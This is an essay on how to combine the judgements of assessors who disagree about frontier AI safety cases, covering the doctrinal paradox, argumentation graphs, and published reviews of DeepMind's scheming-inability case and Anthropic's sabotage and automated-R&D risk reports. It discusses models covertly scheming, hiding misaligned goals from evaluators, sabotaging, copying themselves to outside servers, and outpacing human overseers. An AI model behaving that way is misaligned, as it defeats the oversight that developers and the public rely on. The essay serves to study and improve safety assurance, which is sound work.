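# Combining the judgements of assessors who disagree about an AI safety case

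## What do safety assessors disagree about, and why does the way of combining their views matter?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft, usually for someone who must decide whether the system may run. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) recounts this history and links it to a change in regulation, in which the regulator set goals instead of prescribing measures and the operator had to argue that it had met them. Since 2024 the method has spread to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, according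 to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

The people who write a safety case tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, which makes it hard for them to see its flaws. So developers and regulators use assessors, who are people, teams or organisations that judge the case independently. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* and found that review was among the most common ways of gaining confidence in a case. They also heard complaints that such assessments are subjective. The need for independent assessors may be growing. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI tools can now produce documentation that looks coherent but isn't based on any human understanding.

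Assessors often reach different judgements, and somebody then has to combine them into one. This is hard because two majority-vote procedures that both look fair can produce opposite verdicts from the same opinions.

### The parts of a safety case

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give a detailed template whose top-level claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim is too broad to check directly, so they break it into sub-claims, and break those down again, until they reach statements that a test result can support.

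The top level of the argument splits cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. The conventional branch contains specific routes to harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technically minded person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as a security apprentice. A developer cannot test this on a real power grid, but it can set the model capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The lowest-level claim is therefore only that the model scored no higher on these exercises than an apprentice would, and the evidence for it is the test record.

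Every step from a lower claim to a higher one needs a justification. For example, splitting attacks into two groups works only if the groups cover all attacks, and replacing "cannot help with real attacks" with "fails the exercises" works only if the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues write these conditions into the argument as side-claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) develop the same cyber case in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* and show why stating the conditions helps. In their illustration, a developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims, each about one stage of the response, support this claim. But the stages add up to seven days only if each begins as soon as the previous one ends. If the developer writes that condition down, a reviewer who suspects a delay between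 stages can see which claim to dispute.

An objection of this sort is a defeater: a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from one to the other. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater counts against the claim itself, as when a trial shows that novices break into systems more easily with the model's help. An undermining defeater gives a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the low score is poor evidence if the testers made too little effort to bring out the model's abilities. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the step from the evidence to the claim, as when the score is accurate but the exercises were too unlike real attacks for it to give the claim much support.

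### Facts, support and verdicts

Assessors can disagree about a fact, about whether the evidence supports a claim, or about the final verdict. Some review methods deliberately judge these separately. Diemert and colleagues describe one such method, Holloway and Wasson's iTest, in which the reviewer asks of each small argument whether the premises are acceptable, whether the reasoning is acceptable, and whether accepting the conclusion is justified.

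A dispute about whether evidence supports a claim can easily be mistaken for a dispute about fact. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports an exercise in which two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 60% of the 30 controls, and their scores were within one level of each other for 96.7%. The disagreements clustered where the documentation described a control but the assessors could find no artefact to inspect. For example, a document might describe vulnerability scanning when there was no sign that an automated check enforced it. Both assessors could read the description, but they had to decide whether it was good enough evidence that the control operated. Where the evidence remained ambiguous, the lower score stood. The exercise suggests that a single score can hide what assessors disagree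 about, although two assessors are a very small sample and they were filling in a rubric rather than judging a whole safety case.

The dispute over the novel-attack branch of the cyber template is more purely about whether the evidence supports the claim. Goemans and colleagues support the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks with evidence that the developer monitors for such attacks, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can withdraw the model in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. An assessor could accept that all three arrangements exist and work as described, but still deny that they establish the claim. Goemans and colleagues themselves list the obvious defeater, which is that harm might arrive faster than the monitors can react.

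Assessors who agree on every claim supporting the verdict, including what the tests show, can still disagree about the verdict itself. The template sets no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" risk, arguing that nobody can yet reliably measure frontier AI risk against one. It acknowledges that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation. It also notes that the acceptable level of risk depends on the system's benefits, and it leaves that judgement to others.

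Assessors can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. One might reject a case because the testers ran the tests badly, and another because the tests were well run but were the wrong ones. The developer would have to do quite different work to satisfy each of them. A panel loses this information if it records only verdicts. Voting on the separate points preserves it but creates a different problem.

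### The doctrinal paradox

The problem belongs to judgement aggregation, the study of how a group can form consistent collective judgements on connected questions from the judgements of its members. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) traces the field to work by Kornhauser and Sager on courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if a contract forbade some action and the defendant did it. Three judges can vote so that a majority accepts each condition but a majority rejects liability. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox.

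It carries over to safety assessment almost unchanged. Suppose three assessors agree that the developer has made its case if and only if the test results are sound and the tests represent real attacks. They vote as follows.

| | Are the test results sound? | Do the tests represent real attacks? | Has the developer made its case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor B | Yes | No | No |
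| Assessor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The developer loses by two to one if the panel votes on the conclusion, but wins if the panel votes on the two premises and applies the agreed rule to those votes. Each assessor has reasoned correctly from their own premises. The outcomes differ because each premise is supported by a different majority. A and B think the results are sound, A and C think the tests are representative, and only A thinks both.

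A safety panel that votes separately on each premise of a case can even approve a case that every member thinks has failed. List and Pettit (2002) give an equivalent example in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, in which three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should buy it if, and only if, the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee accepts two of these premises and rejects a different third one, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three employees accept each premise, so a vote on the premises approves the purchase.

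A panel that votes only on the conclusion may have no shared reason for its decision. In the table above, a majority rejects the case, but no majority agrees on what is wrong with it, which is awkward if the developer asks what to fix. Voting on the premises would give the panel public reasons but override what most members think overall. List and Pettit mention a third option, which is to keep the negative conclusion and overturn one of the premises, but somebody then has to choose which premise.

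The paradox can arise even when assessors disagree about the rule that links premises to conclusion. In an example from *Paradoxes*, an introductory web page on the subject, a panel of experts considers three propositions: that carbon dioxide emissions exceed some level, that if they do, temperatures will rise by at least two degrees, and that such a rise will happen. One third of the experts accept all three, one third accept only the claim about emissions, and one third accept only the link between emissions and temperature. Majorities therefore accept the claim about emissions and the link, but reject the rise in temperature. This example is the closer model for a safety panel, whose members disagree about facts, support and verdicts. Majority judgements can be inconsistent whenever the questions include three or more propositions that cannot all be true together but would be consistent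 if any one were dropped. A single inference in a safety case can supply such a set: the test score was low, a low score means that the model is harmless, and the model is not harmless.

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) calculates how often this would happen in the version with two premises. An assessor can consistently hold that both premises are true, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. If these four views are equally likely and three assessors judge independently, the paradox arises in 6 of the 64 possible outcomes, or 9.4%. For large panels the figure approaches 25%. The chance depends heavily on how opinion is spread. If almost nobody rejects both premises and the other three views are about equally common, it is 21.6% for a panel of three and about 62% for a panel of eleven.

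The paradox can arise even when assessors are competent. Suppose that both premises are true and that each assessor has a 60% chance of judging each one correctly. Then only 36% of assessors, on average, will get both right and accept the conclusion. As the panel grows, it becomes almost certain to vote for each premise but against the conclusion, even though the case is sound. List shows that the same happens for any accuracy between 50% and about 71%. These calculations assume that assessors judge independently, but people with similar training who read the same documents surely do not. I would not expect the percentages to describe a real panel, though they make the paradox hard to dismiss as a rare accident.

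A cleverer voting rule would not fully solve the problem either. List and Pettit proved that when a panel judges two separate propositions and a compound of them, such as "both are true", no rule can meet all four of these conditions: it works for any combination of consistent and complete individual judgements, its output is also consistent and complete, it treats all members equally, and it decides each proposition only from the votes on that proposition, using the same standard for all of them. A panel's designer therefore has to give up one of these conditions, whether or not they realise it. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls the theorem the first of a long list. The theorem concerns yes-or-no judgements, and List and Pettit treat combining degrees of confidence as a separate task.

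### A case with five statements

A small invented case will serve to compare the different ways of combining views. It contains five statements about an AI model that a developer wants to release:

- T: the model scored below the danger threshold on cyber tests.
- U: the model cannot give attackers useful help.
- L: releasing the model adds little cyber risk.
- N: the release needs no access restrictions.
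- G: the developer should limit access to vetted users.

All three assessors agree that N attacks G, because anyone who accepts that the release needs no restrictions has a reason to reject limiting it to vetted users. They disagree about which statements support which others.

| | T supports U | U supports L | L supports N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Assessor 2 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
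| Assessor 3 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

Each refusal could have reasonable grounds. Assessor 2 may doubt that capture-the-flag exercises resemble real attacks. Assessor 3 may think that a model might carry out attacks by itself as well as help human attackers, a possibility that Goemans and colleagues leave for later research. Assessor 1 may accept that the risk is small today and still want restrictions, in case outsiders find ways to elicit more capability from the model than the testers did.

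All three assessors can accept the test score. Assessor 1 agrees that the score shows "no useful help" and that this means low risk, but not that low risk justifies unrestricted release. Assessor 2 would accept the argument from "no useful help" to unrestricted release, but does not think the score shows "no useful help". Assessor 3 accepts the step from the score to "no useful help" and the step from low risk to unrestricted release, but not the step from "no useful help" to low risk. So none of them accepts the whole argument from the test score to unrestricted release.

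## How are frontier AI safety cases reviewed, and what happens when reviewers disagree?

Outside reviewers have examined several real safety arguments about frontier AI and, like the three assessors in the invented case, accepted some steps and doubted others. A team of six reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in depth. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has reviewed a series of risk reports by Anthropic, and has more than once agreed with the conclusion while doubting the argument for it.

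### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. The argument makes two claims. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and the setting it is running in) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. The second, based on tests, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, the model cannot cause severe harm whatever its aims are, so DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model's aims are good.

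For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six people each spent roughly a day a week for three months reviewing the argument, about four person-months in total. Between them they had experience of safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

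The team first studied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each member then read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. After that, the team examined the scope of the case, modelled the system and worked out how it could cause harm. Some members weighed the evidence while others looked for counter-arguments. Two members checked the logic of every element, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. They attached the defeaters, or objections, they found to DeepMind's own argument diagram so that a reader can see which claim each one concerns.

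After the members' first reading, which each did alone, their pooled notes already contained many of the problems that the team later analysed. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more problems. These findings support keeping every member's list of doubts, but they raise a problem for any rule that gives all assessors equal weight.

At the end, the team went back to the first list and found significant points that nobody had developed. One was that DeepMind had examined whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to, and another was that the case treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part. The team thought it might have pursued these points with more time, so reviewers can evidently drop an objection that nobody has answered.

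### What the reviewers objected to

The reviewers struggled largely because they could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming. They did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and software around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Two assessors who filled these gaps differently could agree about all the evidence and still reach opposite verdicts.

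The most concrete objection is a rebutting defeater. DeepMind reasons that ordinary workplace oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same level of stealth. The reviewers answer with two accidents that required no stealth, only privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

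Neither example is decisive. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike failure exceeds it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but DeepMind has elsewhere reserved "severe harm" for incidents that significantly harm humanity, and a day of computer crashes may not qualify. Both were also accidents, whereas most of DeepMind's paper concerns a model that causes harm deliberately. But the claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, with no mention of scheming. An assessor who takes that wording literally has good reason to count CrowdStrike against the claim, though one who reads it in light of the rest of the paper may not.

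Other defeaters undermine the evidence. DeepMind described its support for the premise about human oversight as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They also checked the sources DeepMind cited for its claim that severe harm requires basic situational awareness, and judged that these show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

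The reviewers' doubts about the tests are mostly undercutting. Two members asked whether each set of results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, and graded the answer on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacks such stealth in deployment. Their grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern. They did not give numerical estimates in the main text because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They found the exercise valuable as a way of thinking but said its outputs were not directly useful.

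The reviewers also criticised the form of the argument, listing its either-or structure among its departures from the standard claims-argument-evidence notation. I would add that this structure exposes a panel to the doctrinal paradox again, with "or" in place of "and". Suppose one assessor thinks that the model lacks stealth but has situational awareness, a second thinks the reverse, and a third thinks that it has both. Two of the three accept DeepMind's claim that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, but two also think it has stealth, and two think it has situational awareness. A panel deciding by majority would therefore accept the claim while rejecting both of the ways in which it could be true.

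Besides listing defeaters, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment. In the first, the reviewers object to DeepMind's reliance on behavioural tests, partly because they saw no proof that the model had performed as well as it could. In the second, they object to DeepMind's reliance on human oversight, because AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than people can realistically check, and because human overseers are short of time and tend to trust the machine. In the third, they argue that testing a finished product is never enough in aviation, nuclear power or medicine, where assessors also examine the organisation and the process that produced it.

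The team concluded that the case had important gaps by the standard a high-stakes deployment would require. It added that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to DeepMind, and it praised the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly. The verdict concerns the argument and does not imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers had set out to show that the system was unsafe, a technique they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to counter the bias of a case's writers. This is a sensible way to find faults, but anyone combining their judgement with that of an assessor who had tried to be neutral would need to know about the difference.

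### Judging before reading the developer's assessment

The reviewers recommend asking a developer how confident it is in its top-level claim, or at least which parts of the case it considers weakest. Ideally, though, they would first identify the weakest parts themselves. They give similar advice about residual risk (the risk that remains after the developer has taken its precautions) and about the ways the system might cause harm. An assessor who starts with the developer's answer may be drawn towards it and never think of the alternatives.

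They apply the same principle within the team, where members should assess a question individually before discussing it. Independent assessment matters for any method of combining views, because if every assessor begins by reading the developer's list of weak points, six reports that agree may contain little more information than one.

The advice is plausible, but this review did not test it. DeepMind had not published an estimate of its confidence or quantified the residual risk, so the reviewers had nothing to compare their own judgements with. They also chose not to assess confidence themselves, because they thought this would be of little value while so many defeaters remained unanswered. Doing everything independently also meant the team spent time reconstructing risk analyses and system models that DeepMind might already have had. The team says that with closer contact it could have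 rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

In the published account of the process, reviewers read the case separately, criticise each other's views and discuss the case as a group. A team leader sorts the initial doubts and assigns the work. The account contains no rule for handling disagreements that remain after the discussion.

### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

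Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues from a set of claims to a conclusion about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. These reports serve much the same purpose as safety cases, though they go by another name. An early outside assessment of one was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the report METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible.

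In its 2026 reviews, METR picks out the main claims in a report and records three judgements about each: whether Anthropic has presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself agrees with the claim. METR may use evidence from outside the report for the third judgement, so it can record that a claim is true but badly supported.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. METR judged the three central claims as follows:

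| Claim | Quality of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is sufficient to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

METR accepted the premise and the conclusion but was not convinced by the reasoning that connected them. Anthropic had used AI research as an early indicator for all other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It also objected that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. For instance, AI systems might do all the engineering and run all the experiments while humans still chose the direction.

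METR agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. Its own tests had given it a view of the model's abilities, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the original report alone. A panel that recorded only final verdicts would list METR and Anthropic as agreeing. It would miss that METR's agreement rested partly on months of public use, evidence that nobody can have when deciding whether to release a new model.

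METR's way of grading flaws has a related problem. It calls an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but "critical" only if it is serious enough to affect the key conclusion. METR found no critical issues in this report, but said that without the external evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. Assessors who know different things about the model can therefore grade the same flaw differently. Adding up such grades across a panel would mix opinions about the argument with opinions about its conclusion.

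The evidence METR criticised most was itself a set of judgements. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which meant any probability below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was practically zero.

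Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. It proposed a more accurate summary, which was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR also noted that questioning only the people whose answers implied higher risk could bias the result. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, and it classed the issue as minor, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Anyone running a panel could make the same mistake by asking only the dissenters to reconsider.

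Anthropic planned to correct its description of the survey, so METR wrote two versions of its review. The updated version leaves out a significant issue and a minor one that METR expected the corrections to fix. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original, which assesses the report as METR first received it. Keeping both versions is useful because someone who read only the updated review would think the case had done better under review than it did.

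METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows the same kind of split. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It agreed with three of the four general claims Anthropic offered in support and was uncertain about the fourth, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic had also argued that each of eight specific routes to a catastrophe contributed little risk. METR agreed about five and "mostly" agreed about the other three.

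### Disagreements that come from unequal information

In the sabotage review, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and marked the places where private answers had changed its assessment. For example, METR first called the lack of information on whether Anthropic's training might reward a model for seeking power a significant issue. It reduced this to a minor issue after Anthropic shared more results from its checks. A second assessor who had only the public report would have had good reason to still call the issue significant.

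New information can also affect a conclusion in two directions. Anthropic told METR that one of its tests, which measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

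METR's access has varied a lot between reviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about misalignment, several with numbered sub-claims, and includes a review of that assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

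METR saw far more material for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are consistent, because an early warning is meant to go off while the risk is still low. But the disagreement about the threshold has practical consequences, and a record containing only "risk: low" would omit it.

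On the same day, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In response, METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Members of METR's team also disagreed with each other, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although METR did conclude that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier.

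Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Redacting them may be the right decision, but it leaves other assessors unable to judge whether METR interpreted the evidence well, and they cannot add much to METR's view if they have to take its main inputs on trust.

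### The critique from safety engineering

Assessors with the same information can still disagree about what a safety case ought to contain. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases from other industries while leaving out much of the practice. In those industries, a safety case covers a system from its design until it goes out of service. Engineers identify hazards, remove or reduce them, and document the remaining risk. A named person or organisation then decides whether to accept that risk. What they call "alignment safety cases" are mostly arguments, made once a model is finished, that tests have found no dangerous behaviour. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of the engineering decisions behind it, not merely because it didn't crash during testing.

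The criticism matters because one of the main reasons for using safety cases in AI is their track record in other industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. That record is evidence only for the methods that produced it, so developers who leave those methods out cannot claim much support from it.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers build the safety argument from a hazard log and a systematic risk assessment. To decide how much risk to accept, they point to the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets whoever is responsible for the risk stop reducing it once the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They illustrate their approach with an argument that covers the danger of a model that only appears to be aligned and the danger of a model with knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear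 weapons. For each danger, the argument includes evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

They acknowledge that many of the quantitative methods engineers use in other fields may not work for systems as complex and unpredictable as large AI models. They also acknowledge that some alignment researchers discuss earlier stages of development, but want those discussions to be more detailed.

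No developer or alignment researcher appears to have published a direct reply to the critique, but the existing literature suggests what one might look like. Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 framework is one of the critique's main targets, chose to focus on deployment decisions and said that others could adapt the framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, has made a different criticism of safety cases, arguing that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues accept this criticism of safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, but they think a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

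The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case share many of these concerns. They also looked for a hazard analysis and a clear account of residual risk, and denied that product tests are enough. But they recommend counter-cases, which puts them in some tension with Feakins and colleagues, who object to a similar proposal by Clymer and colleagues to review a "risk case" (an argument that the system is dangerous) alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues note that authorities including the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

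METR takes another approach, asking whether Anthropic's evidence and reasoning support the claims that Anthropic chose to make. The three headings in its reviews have no obvious place for the objection that a developer never kept a hazard log. A safety engineer could reasonably fail a report whose individual claims METR had marked as sufficient, and further test results would not settle their disagreement. If both sat on a panel, they would first have to agree on which standard to apply.

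### Who will assess, and under what duty

Outside review has so far depended largely on developers choosing to allow it. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports, a phrase the commentator thezvi highlights in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review, but had not done so for the August report when thezvi discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

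In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish assessments without Anthropic's prior approval, but Anthropic can still redact limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. Earlier in the year, METR had reviewed the February report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, and had said it wanted to move away from them.

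Other evaluators may soon join METR. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic has also approached Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face, and plans to divide evaluators into three tiers with different access and publication rights. Evaluators must be independent of the developer, so they cannot hold its shares or take its funding. More evaluators should bring a wider range of expertise, but the tiers will also mean that assessors see different evidence about the same model, which is how some of the differences in METR's earlier reviews arose.

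Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, while AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Such measures determine who may assess a model and how often, but not how to reconcile an auditor's findings with those of an embedded evaluator.

Neither CNA nor Punto Informatico reports any rule for resolving disagreements between Anthropic's evaluators, and no published review of a frontier AI safety case appears to have combined its assessors' judgements by a vote or another formal rule. METR might again find it plausible that a model has crossed a warning threshold, while a second evaluator with less access concludes that it has not. Unless it has been agreed in advance how to weigh the two reports, Anthropic will decide which to act on.

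## How are assessors' views written as graphs and combined by vote?

Evaluators of frontier AI have no agreed rule for combining their judgements. Researchers in computational argumentation, who model how arguments support and defeat one another, have proposed several rules for debates in general. They write each person's view as a graph, in which the points are statements and the arrows show which statements count for or against others. The group then votes on each arrow, and the arrows that win enough votes make up the group's graph.

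This approach suits people who accept the same facts but disagree about what follows from them. Chen (2021), in *Collective Argumentation*, illustrates it with two statements: that AI increases the automation of work, and that AI will cost more people their jobs. Some people think the claim about automation supports the claim about jobs, because machines will take over tasks that people do now. Others deny this, because automation could lower prices and create new occupations. Both sides can agree that AI increases automation, but they disagree about whether the graph should have an arrow from that claim to the claim about jobs.

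### Statements, attacks and supports

Such a graph is called a bipolar argumentation framework, "bipolar" because it has arrows for both support and attack. It is a triple ⟨X, →, ⇒⟩, where X is the list of statements, A → B means that A attacks B, and A ⇒ B means that A supports B. No statement may both directly attack and directly support the same statement.

In the invented case about releasing a model, the assessors disagree about whether the low test score supports "no useful help" (T ⇒ U), whether "no useful help" supports low risk (U ⇒ L), and whether low risk supports unrestricted release (L ⇒ N). They agree that unrestricted release attacks limiting access to vetted users (N → G).

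Earlier graphs, which Dung introduced in 1995, had only attacks. A statement could help another only by attacking one of its attackers, so a test record could not count in favour of a claim until somebody had objected to the claim. Claudette Cayrol and Marie-Christine Lagasquie-Schiex later added supports as a separate relation, as Budán, Cobo and colleagues (2019) recount in *Bipolar in Temporal Argumentation Framework*.

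Rebutting and undermining defeaters are easy to draw in such a graph, as attacks on the claim or on the evidence. Undercutting defeaters are harder to draw because they attack the step from the evidence to the claim, and arrows in these graphs can point only at statements, not at other arrows. An assessor who thinks the exercises were too unlike real attacks can refuse to accept T ⇒ U, but the graph then won't show why. Alternatively, she can ask the panel to add the statement "the exercises resemble real attacks", which other statements can then attack. The side-claims in Goemans and colleagues' template serve a similar purpose. A real panel would often have trouble drawing defeaters, since most of the doubts about the tests in the review of DeepMind's case were undercutting.

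### Three meanings of "support"

An attack means, fairly clearly, that anyone who accepts the attacking statement has a reason to reject its target. But support has no single interpretation, as Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex point out in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, where they compare three proposals.

Claim A **deductively supports** claim B if anyone who accepts A must also accept B. For example, "the model runs on machines with no outside connection" deductively supports "the model cannot send files out of the building".

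A gives B **necessary support** if anyone who accepts B must also accept A. For example, "the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities" is necessary for "the score is a reliable guide to what the model can do". Serious effort isn't enough, because the testers could have worked hard on the wrong exercises.

**Evidential support** uses a class of prima facie statements, which need no support from anything else. Every other statement needs a line of support from at least one of them. In a safety case, the log of the test runs might be a prima facie statement, while "the model cannot give attackers useful help" would need a line of support starting from something like the log. On this reading, the formal version of Feakins and colleagues' complaint about the novel-attack branch of the cyber template is that an assessor could not accept the claim without a line of support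 from the evidence.

Deductive and necessary support both create attacks that nobody has drawn. Suppose that "the machines have no outside connection" supports "the model cannot send files out of the building", which attacks "the model could copy itself to a rented server". On the deductive reading, anyone who accepts the first claim must accept the second, and so has a reason to reject the third. This is a supported attack, in which A supports a statement, directly or through others, and that statement attacks B.

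Necessary support creates indirect attacks in a different way. For example, "the testers gave the model one attempt at each exercise" might attack "the testers made a serious effort". Anyone who accepts the first statement has a reason to give up the second. If they do, they must also give up the claim that the score is reliable, because it depends on the testers' effort. This is a secondary attack, in which A attacks a statement that supports B, directly or through other statements. Giving up a statement here means no longer accepting it, which is weaker than believing it false, since the score might still be right by luck.

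An arrow whose meaning is unclear can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. If the machines had an outside connection, the model might still be unable to send files out, because a filter could stop it. So an attack on a deductive supporter does not carry over to the claim that the supporter backs. Likewise, an assessor who accepts that the testers tried hard is not committed to everything that would follow from a reliable score. Chen counts both supported and secondary attacks whatever the assessor meant by the arrow, which is stricter than either reading alone.

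*A Principle-Based Robustness Analysis of Labeling-Based Bipolar Argumentation Semantics* explains that these readings can also be used to reduce a graph with support and attack arrows to one with attacks only, because they turn supports into extra attacks. But a panel that did this before voting would be voting on consequences of the assessors' views, and could lose track of which supports each assessor had accepted.

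### Which statements an assessor can hold together

After drawing a graph, an assessor can check which sets of its statements she can accept together. The test she uses is called a semantics, and a set that passes is called an extension. A statement is acceptable under a semantics if it belongs to at least one extension.

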